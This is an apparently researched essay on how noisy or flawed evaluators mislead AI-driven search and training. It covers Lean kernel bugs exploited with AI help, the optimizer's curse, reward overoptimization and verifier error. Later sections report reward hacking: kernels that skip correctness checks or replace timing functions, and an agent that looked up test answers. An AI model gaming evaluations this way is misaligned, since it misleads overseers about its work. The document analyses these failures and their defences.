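The kernel has had bugs too. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that allowed a malicious program to prove any statement, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

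Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. This one did get past the kernel, even with comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledged. According to the developers' explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested data types without checking them, and those parameters could hide a false proof.

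Nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, didn't catch the error either. It examined the dropped part, but an unrelated bug made it accept what it found there. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the kernel bug came to light, but older copies still accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda bug report.

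Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report, but Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such cases. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." An honest user is unlikely to hit these bugs by accident. Lean's normal interface would have rejected the faulty Collatz definition, so the proof had to bypass that interface. A search loop scored on getting proofs accepted has more incentive to try unusual routes.

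These bugs are still easier to deal with than most measurement errors. A false proof of a famous conjecture attracts scrutiny that a kernel timing 3% too fast does not, and rerunning old proofs on the repaired checker exposes any that relied on the bug.

The larger limitation is that many results have no formal proof to check. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to write a Lean proof for one of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions. AlphaProof couldn't handle the harder mathematics of the four-dimensional version, so they checked that proof by hand.

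### What a proof about software leaves out

Programs can have formal proofs too, but a proven program can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes someone testing a program verified in Lean. The tester found two bugs outside the proven code. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

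*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) names these two kinds of failure. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and the evaluator's assumptions about it. A sound proof shows that the program meets the written requirements in every situation covered by the assumptions, but it can't show that either the requirements or the assumptions are right.

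They illustrate both gaps with a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. An optimizer increased its throughput about sixfold, and the result passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the winning program saved only the pattern's starting point and regenerated the values when asked. The requirements did not include keeping whatever a client sends, and the test assumed values far more predictable than real ones. A formal verifier given the same requirements and assumptions would also have accepted the program.

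Either gap can occur alone. In another of their examples, an optimizer had to spread work evenly among parts of an AI model, and it improved its score by sending no work to some of them. Better test data would not have helped, because the requirements omitted the rule that every part must receive work. Conversely, a proof that a database survives crashes may assume that the disk saves data on command. If it doesn't, the database can lose data even though the requirements and the proof are correct.

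Krentsel and colleagues also name an evaluation gap, which occurs when the evaluator accepts a program that violates the written requirements. The circle-packing tolerance and the Lean kernel bugs fit this description, and better checking can in principle remove such errors. The autoconvolution formula is closer to a requirement gap. A circle packing has almost no model gap, since it doesn't have to run anywhere.

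They argue that nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed for software in an open, changing world. However detailed a description of the environment is, a proof based on it can't show that it includes everything important. The argument is convincing about certification, but it doesn't show that the gaps are large. They also accept that both gaps can close for a narrow enough task. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum, starting again from 0 after 255. It has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a proof can cover them all. If people also care how quickly the adder works or how much power it uses, both gaps can open again.

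The TriMul kernel has the same problem. Someone could prove that it returns the right output for every valid input, within the allowed rounding error, which would be better than testing a few matrices. But the search is for a faster kernel, and a proof about running time would need assumptions about the state of the machine.

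## Why does choosing the best of many noisy scores overstate the winner?

Choosing the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high, even when the noise on every score averages zero. An engineer who times one kernel chosen in advance is as likely to underestimate its speed as to overestimate it, but one who times a hundred and keeps the one that measured fastest will nearly always overestimate its speed.

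### The arithmetic

If we ignore systematic error for now, a candidate's score is V = q + ε, where q is its quality and ε is random measurement error. We assume q and ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation σq measures how much quality varies between candidates, and σε measures how much repeat scores of the same candidate vary.

Let m(N) be the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large N it grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before.

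The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σε²). The highest of N scores therefore averages

m(N) · √(σq² + σε²).

To find the winner's quality, let k = σq² / (σq² + σε²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Then write q = kV + r, where r is whatever the score doesn't explain. The covariance of r with V is σq² − k(σq² + σε²), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so picking a candidate for its high V reveals nothing about its r, which still averages zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore k times its expected score:

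m(N) · σq² / √(σq² + σε²).

Subtracting this from the expected score leaves the gap:

m(N) · σε² / √(σq² + σε²).

Since k doesn't depend on N, increasing N doesn't change the share of the winner's lead that is genuine. But the lead grows with m(N), so the gap grows too.

### A hundred kernels, timed once each

Suppose a search proposes new kernels that are, on average, no faster than the old one. Their true speed-ups have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a single timing has a random error of 3 points. These values are illustrative, but GPU clock drift alone can produce timing errors of that size. The table gives the winner's expected speed-up.

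| Candidates | Reported, one timing each | True, one timing each | Reported, nine timings each | True, nine timings each | Exact score (reported and true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 11.7% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

When each candidate is timed once, k is 4/13, so less than a third of the winner's measured lead is real. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 adds 6.2 points to the reported speed-up but only 1.9 to the true one.

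Averaging nine independent timings cuts the random error from 3 points to 1. For 100 candidates, the gap falls from 6.3 points to 1.1. The winner's true gain also rises, from 2.8% to 4.5%, because the search picks better kernels. Using the same 900 timings to test 900 candidates once each would have raised the true gain to only about 3.6%. The benefit of averaging depends on the timings being independent, and nine timings in a row on the same hot processor share much of their error.

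An exact checker has σε = 0, so its gap is zero however many candidates it scores. It would also need only seven or eight candidates to achieve the same true gain as choosing from 100 candidates using single timings.

### The optimizer's curse

The effect is older than AI search. Smith and Winkler (2006) described it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is m(3), so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

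The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 when the values are three standard deviations apart.

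A search loop that has nearly run out of improvements is close to the worst case, because its candidates are almost equally good. If 100 kernels were all exactly as fast as the old one, the winner in the example above would still show a speed-up of about 7.5%.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what one would expect before seeing it. In the kernel example, this means multiplying every score by k, which reduces the winner's 9.0% to 2.8%. When every score is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, so the remedy corrects the forecast without finding a better kernel. It also requires estimates of σq and σε, which a loop that times each candidate once can't provide. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar Bayesian analysis, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which the blogger and colleagues published a year after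 Smith and Winkler.

### Testing the formula

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, state the same result in terms of ρ, the correlation between score and quality. By their formula, picking the best of N by a noisy score gives ρ times the gain of picking by an exact score. Here ρ is the square root of k, so it is 0.55 for the kernels with one timing each.

In simulations of 20,000 searches for each combination of ρ and N, the results stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, selecting by the noisy score achieved 50.2% of the gain from selecting by the exact score. Because the simulation draws its numbers from the assumed normal distributions, it confirms the algebra but doesn't provide evidence about real evaluators.

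They also derived how many more candidates a search needs when its scores are noisy to match one with exact scores. For very large searches, the required number approaches N^(1/ρ²), or N⁴ at ρ = 0.5. By that formula, matching ten exact scores would take 10,000 noisy ones. The number is much smaller at practical sizes. Solving ρ·m(N′) = m(N) directly gives about 570, and in their tests this equation predicted the required number to within 3.4%.

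Their experiments with actual programs fit the formula less well. They trained a scorer to judge short programs from surface features, in a language with about 10 billion possible programs, and its correlation with true performance was about 0.50. With 4,096 candidates, its choices earned only 32% of the reward that running the programs would have secured. Language models judging Python code erred in the other direction. One had a correlation of only 0.12, yet its choices from 32 candidates earned 74% of the best available reward. (Part of that 74% is reward that a random pick would have earned too.)

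Selection uses only the order of the scores, while ordinary correlation also depends on their spacing. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks and used the actual distribution of quality, their median prediction error for the language-model judge was about 4%. The error was larger for the surface-feature scorer, whose mistakes followed patterns that a single correlation can't capture.

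They also looked for overrated programs among ordinary attempts, which were not designed to fool the judge. From each batch of 32, they took the program whose judged score most exceeded its test result, and the average excess was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the test results to choose these programs, 0.53 is the average of the largest overstatements in each batch, not the gap a search would typically produce. Still, the batches contained heavily overrated programs that a search could select. Code from a model told to deceive the judge was less successful at fooling it, with a gap of −0.21.

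### When more searching makes the winner worse

Under the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so searching more never lowers the winner's expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same shrinkage by k, then reports data that contradict this prediction.

Its gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For each prompt, the researchers drew n answers, kept the proxy's favourite and looked up its gold score. The gold scores followed

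R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit searches of up to 60,000. Best-of-n selection increases d slowly, from 2.4 to only 3.2 over that sixtyfold increase in answers.

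They attribute part of the shortfall to ordinary noise, but the decline mainly to proxies failing on unusual answers. These errors are systematic, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. But they vary between candidates, so choosing the highest score still tends to overstate the winner.

In a larger follow-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can usefully search with a given amount of evaluation data. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The true gain grew roughly like

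√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the search effort, equal to d² for best-of-n. This fitted the data closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so selection can do no better, on average, than finding the best of those 2M. Beyond that point, additional searching has no more information to use. More comparisons raise this limit slowly, since doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. Aouad and colleagues conclude that search effort should grow with ln M and no faster.

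### Some candidates are noisier than others

The simple model gives every candidate the same σε, which is unrealistic for kernels. Very short kernels, for example, have noisier timings because fixed delays make up more of each measurement.

Suppose 50 of the 100 kernels are steady, with a random error of 1 point, and 50 are erratic, with an error of 5 points. True quality has the same spread in both groups. The highest-scoring steady kernel will have a measured gain of about 5.0% and a true gain of about 4.0%. The highest-scoring erratic kernel will have a measured gain of about 12.1% and a true gain of about 1.7%. A loop that keeps the highest score will almost always choose the erratic kernel and lose more than half of the available improvement.

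Here the Bayesian correction does change the ranking. It multiplies steady kernels' scores by 4/5 and erratic kernels' scores by 4/29, so the steady kernel ranks higher. Timing erratic kernels more often would also help.

Noise can also depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which only mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of average, have noisy scores. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But above a certain score, nearly all candidates are mediocre ones that got lucky, because errors large enough to produce such scores are more common than candidates good enough to earn them. This remains true however high the threshold is set, so selecting for higher scores doesn't find better candidates.

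### Rare, very large errors

A normal distribution almost never produces extreme values. A single very large error is much more likely in a heavy-tailed distribution, because the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Kwa and colleagues proved two results about a search that keeps only candidates scoring above a rising threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error has a thin enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no ceiling, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their average quality falls back to that of all candidates, so the search achieves nothing however high the scores. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because, with a heavy tail, a very high score is most likely due to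 one huge error, and candidates with huge errors are on average no better than the rest.

Interference usually slows programs down, so extreme errors in timing a new kernel tend to understate its speed. But if the evaluator also times the old kernel again for each comparison, an interruption during the old kernel's run makes the new kernel look faster than it is.

Suppose this happens once in 1,000 comparisons and adds 50 points to the measured speed-up. The winner's true gain is then about 1.7% with 10 candidates, 2.5% with 100 and 1.5% with 1,000. The largest search does worst because it has a 63% chance of including at least one such accident, and the affected candidate then wins. So random error alone can produce the rise and fall that the normal model rules out. Taking the median of several comparisons would remove nearly all of these accidents.

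Whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also thought independence probably fails in practice, which could explain why gold scores decline even when the tails are thin.

### Building on lucky candidates

The formulas describe a search that draws N candidates separately and then picks one. But a search loop builds on its winners, which changes the result in two opposing ways.

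A rewritten kernel inherits its parent's real improvements but not the random error in its parent's timing. If a search runs ten rounds of ten kernels, with each round starting from the last winner and varying as widely as the first, true gains accumulate at about 1.7 points a round and reach 17, while the final winner's score overstates its true gain by only 3.8. Drawing all 100 kernels at the start gives a true gain of 2.8 and an overstatement of 6.3. Real searches run out of easy improvements, so 17 is optimistic, but random error still doesn't build up from round to round.

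That holds only if the loop scores the current winner again when comparing it with a new candidate. Many loops keep the winner's old score as the score to beat. Suppose the incumbent measured 9.0% faster but is truly 2.8% faster, and a rewrite truly gains another 2 points. A single timing of the rewrite has only about an 8% chance of beating 9.0%, but a 75% chance of beating the incumbent's true value.

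Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* and call it "ratchet slippage". Their loop tries to improve a language model's travel planning by rewriting its harness, which is the prompts, tools and other code around the model. In one early attempt, a lucky evaluation set too high a score to beat, and the loop rejected the next eight candidates. In another, on a different model, the loop accepted four edits over ten rounds that together made the system worse.

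They responded by scoring each candidate on four runs and measuring the winner again before the next round. They also derived an upper limit on the winner's expected overstatement, s√(2 ln K), where s is the noise in one reading and K is the number of candidates. The limit holds for normally distributed noise, whatever the candidates' true quality. With 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06 for single runs and half that for four-run averages.

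The size of the overstatement varied. In three rounds with the smaller of the two main models, the winners first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The average drop of about 0.03 is sizeable, given that the whole 13-round search improved the score by 0.136. With the larger model, three winners went from 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 to 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390, so there was no overstatement on average.

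Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study what to report after such a search. They define the "winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking" as the gap between the winner's score and the performance on new data expected from the whole procedure of searching and then using the result. They tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods. The winner's score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on subject and method.

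Some of that excess is real quality, because the reference is the average of all the shortlisted prompts and the winner may actually be better than most of them. Another comparison in the same data isolates luck better. When Zhang and colleagues chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits, the reported result fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and method. Using half as many questions also makes the choice a little worse, so luck probably accounts for slightly less than the full drop.

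## Which does more harm, random error or systematic error?

Systematic error usually does more harm than random error of similar size if the search can find candidates that trigger it and then produce more like them. Random error mostly wastes evaluations, though enough of it can do as much damage as a systematic error that the search exploits. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about noisy scoring, largely because they tested different kinds of error.

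Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that models learn well from scores with double-digit error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report large losses in performance. In both studies, a model attempted each problem several times, a verifier marked the attempts, and training made the better-marked ones more likely. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so correct verdicts on other occasions usually outweighed a wrong one. Zhu and Kang put wrong answers in the answer key, which rewarded the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model "persistent verifier blind spots".

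### The chance of meeting an exploit

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that beats every honest score. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one is

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

The chance that a search has come across at least one exploit is about 1% after 10 candidates, 10% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The chance that it returns an exploit is the same, because the exploit outranks every honest candidate. A search as large as the one for the TriMul kernel, with 25,600 candidates, would come across about 26 exploits on average.

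Unlike the equally rare timing accidents in the previous section, an exploit gets the same high score on every repeat and usually remains when the kernel is rewritten. Once a loop starts building on a kernel that contains an exploit, exploits can become far more common than one in 1,000.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies searches that stop at the first solution to pass an imperfect verifier, such as unit tests that accept some wrong programs. If a fraction c of candidates is correct and passes, and a fraction f is wrong but passes, the first accepted candidate is correct with probability c/(c + f). With c at 1 in 10,000 and f at 1 in 1,000, that probability is 9%, however many attempts the search makes. The same f therefore does more harm on harder problems, where c is smaller.

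### AIRA2: overfitting or faulty evaluation?

Agents that search for machine-learning programs often improve for a while and then get worse on new data. Earlier researchers attributed this decline to overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested whether faulty evaluation could explain it instead. They ran Meta's research agent of the same name on 30 past Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Their main measure was the agent's percentile rank on each competition's leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

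In the earlier set-up, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once, at random, and uses the same division for every candidate:

- Agents train their models on 80% of the data.
- Another 10% provides the score that guides the search. Agents never see its labels.
- The last 10% selects the final winner. Neither the agents nor the search see it before then.

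A separate container runs each evaluation and returns only the score to the agents. The contest's own test set measures the final result without influencing the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran each contest three times for 72 hours, with and without this protocol, and found these average percentile ranks:

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
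| Hidden, fixed evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are about 4 points. The table implies that the protocol added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Either way the benefit is large, even though the protocol withholds a fifth of the training data.

They then checked for overfitting to the 10% that guided the search. Serious overfitting should have made the test results of winners chosen by search score worse as the search went on. Instead, the results kept improving, and choosing winners on the unseen 10% made little difference. Choosing with the test set itself would have added only about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. They conclude that "evaluation noise" caused the earlier decline, but say overfitting may become a problem with more computing power.

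But their "noise" includes both kinds of error. A lucky split of the data is random error. They also describe an agent whose scoring code compared text labels with numerical ones and reported a perfect error of 0 whatever the model predicted. Running that code again would give 0 again, so the error is systematic. The protocol addressed both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. It is good evidence, though, that reusing a hidden set of data for 72 hours did little harm.

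Hiding the labels doesn't help when the answers are public. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the recorded best result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with 5 of those. On a finance question-answering task, the agent downloaded the original dataset, looked up the test answers, and scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78.

### Errors that average out, and errors that stay

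Plesner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of attempts with probability p. Training depends on each attempt's advantage, A, which measures how far its mark is above or below the group's average. Reversing every result turns A into −A, so the average signal is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

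At p = 20%, 60% of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. At p = 50%, the test results carry no information on average.

Without noise, the trained model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. Noise rates of 5% to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, 25% lowered it by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0, and the score dropped sharply once noise reached 40%. There were only 90 held-out problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At a 10% noise rate, reversing each test result independently lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

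They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 even as the judge's own marks rose. The model may have learned to exploit the smaller judge's systematic errors, but there was only one run with each judge and nobody identified a specific exploit.

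Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used as "100% incorrect" and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. They removed those and trained a mathematics model on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, was 9% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so it was already inclined to give them.

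When only 10% of the answers were wrong, however, accuracy fell by 1.5%. Each wrong answer applied to a single question, so there was no trick that worked on every question. At low error rates, the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

### Why false acceptances can do more harm

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding faults to an exact checker for decimal sums. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Systematic false rejections had a similar effect. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

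Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model stopped improving before it reached its usual performance. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

Training moves a model towards whatever the checker accepts. If the model finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts, it will produce that kind of answer more often, and if the checker keeps rejecting a kind of correct answer, the model will learn to avoid it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling and reward are enough for this to happen, without access to the checker's code.

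The effect also shows why a fixed error rate can mislead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

In this theory, a model can learn as long as J is positive. But when Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. At that point J is about zero even if the checker accepts every correct answer, because it accepts nearly every wrong one too. When they accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the checker started with fewer errors but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

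Similarly, in a search that keeps the best candidate, wrongly accepting a candidate usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If the evaluator scores the 100 kernels from the previous section exactly but wrongly rejects a random fifth of them, the expected speed-up of the selected kernel falls only from 5.0% to 4.9%. If it wrongly accepts one kernel that skips the computation, the search will probably select that kernel. False rejections become harmful when good candidates are rare, or when the evaluator rejects every candidate that uses a promising method.

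The evidence is mixed. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false rejections more damaging than random false acceptances on school mathematics problems. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates separately, but swapping the rates in their set-up leaves most of the training signal unchanged, so their experiment can't show which type of error is more damaging.

### Degrading an exact verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true score of every answer can be calculated. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on features such as the user's role and the data's destination. A language model must explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards citing the necessary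 features and penalises citing irrelevant ones.

They then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways that resemble shortcuts and faults in real verifiers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored the same answers without affecting training. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards (one figure per run) |
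|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% per feature | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% per feature | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
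| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to exploit this. In one run, the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The degraded verifier gave the trained model a score of 0.940, while the model's true score had fallen to 0.667.

Random noise at 15% did about as much damage as systematic error, so random error isn't always mild. The 15% rate applies to each of ten features, so about 80% of the explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) had at least one corrupted feature. But the noisy verifier's scores were lower than the true ones, so someone watching the training would have seen a disappointing result instead of a false success.

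Verifiers that mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm, even when their scores were far from the true ones. Arunkumar and colleagues measured ranking errors by s, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the model anything. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that overstated quality on average and 0.77 for those that understated it. Overstatement was therefore about 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of ranking error reaching the model. For the run with a true score of 0.667, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.21. The actual loss, compared with exact training, was 0.20.

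A repeat of the experiment with different software and models gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 10.5. The loss from the verifier that encouraged extra citations was also smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size. The difference is also only indirect evidence about random and systematic error, because the verifiers that understated quality included some with systematic faults as well as the noisy ones.

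### Persistent errors that training does not amplify

Tests that repeatedly accept the same wrong answers don't always make the trained model much worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on Python problems using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a replacement set of about 100. The original tests accepted many wrong programs, which inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. After 400 steps, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems than those trained on the replacement set.

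The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests the model hadn't found one trick to repeat. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, also concludes that harm depends less on the error rate than on whether a model can find and reproduce the error, though the strong evidence covers only a narrow set of settings.

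Zhang's result is less reassuring for search than for training. Training combines thousands of verdicts, so scattered false acceptances may have little effect on the model's ability. But a search returns a single program, and if it passed by mistake, the user gets a wrong program, however rare such mistakes are.

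## How do programs exploit the environment that measures them?

A kernel is a program that often runs in the same process as the timer and the correctness check, whereas a circle packing is a list of numbers that does nothing while an evaluator checks it. The kernel can read memory that the timer and the check have used, see the inputs before the clock starts, and even replace the function that reads the clock. Its score therefore depends on how it interacts with the timer and the check as well as on how fast it computes. Selection favours any candidate that raises its score by exploiting the measurement, whether or not its author intended it to.

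### Circuits that used the laboratory

The earliest clear cases come from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one using 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. A program loaded each design onto the chip, measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two signals, and bred new designs from the better ones. After 5,000 generations of 50 designs each, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

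Thompson's evolved circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Holding those cells at constant values still made the circuit perform worse, so they must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the 10°C range in which it evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson suspected that it would also perform worse on a second chip, and proposed scoring every design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design could no longer score well by relying on the quirks of one chip.

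Thompson's circuit performed its task under the test conditions, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that scored well without performing theirs. The experiment aimed to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors. The score rewarded a stable frequency close to the target. It also rewarded strong output, even if that output was noise, because evolution had failed to get started without this reward.

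Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other high-scoring circuits used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals stayed stable enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to pass for oscillation. Earlier circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

Selection kept the circuits that used something in the laboratory to exploit a loophole in the score. The mutations were random, so the circuits arose without any intent to cheat.

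### Sakana AI's correction

The same problem appeared in GPU kernels written by language models. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search system that writes kernels for Nvidia's processors. The company said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Outside testers couldn't confirm the gains. Later that month, Sakana AI apologised and said the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

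*Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, describes a memory flaw in KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluator ran the trusted PyTorch version immediately before the new kernel, so the new kernel's output could land in memory that PyTorch had just used and that still held the right answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, has seen kernels pass this way without computing anything. *Kevin* fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first, when the right answer was not yet in memory.

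In Sakana AI's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

Some of the excluded speed-up involved no tampering. One kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version, and the original announcement's best results had included a similar 57-fold gain. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, and the kernel skipped the zeros that the PyTorch version multiplied. The improvement is correct, but a competent programmer wouldn't use that baseline. Another kernel was 124 times as fast on a task that applied softmax, which rescales a set of numbers to sum to 1, to one number at a time. The result is always 1, so the kernel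 could output 1 without calculating it.

### Tricks against the timer

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how kernels exploit an evaluator. The benchmark, built at Nvidia, contains 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. The researchers had AI agents write fast kernels for every task, and their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking.

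| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision | 259 (6.4%) | Tighter error tolerances |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | Compare the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Hiding work in another GPU queue | 100 (2.5%) | Allow only one queue |
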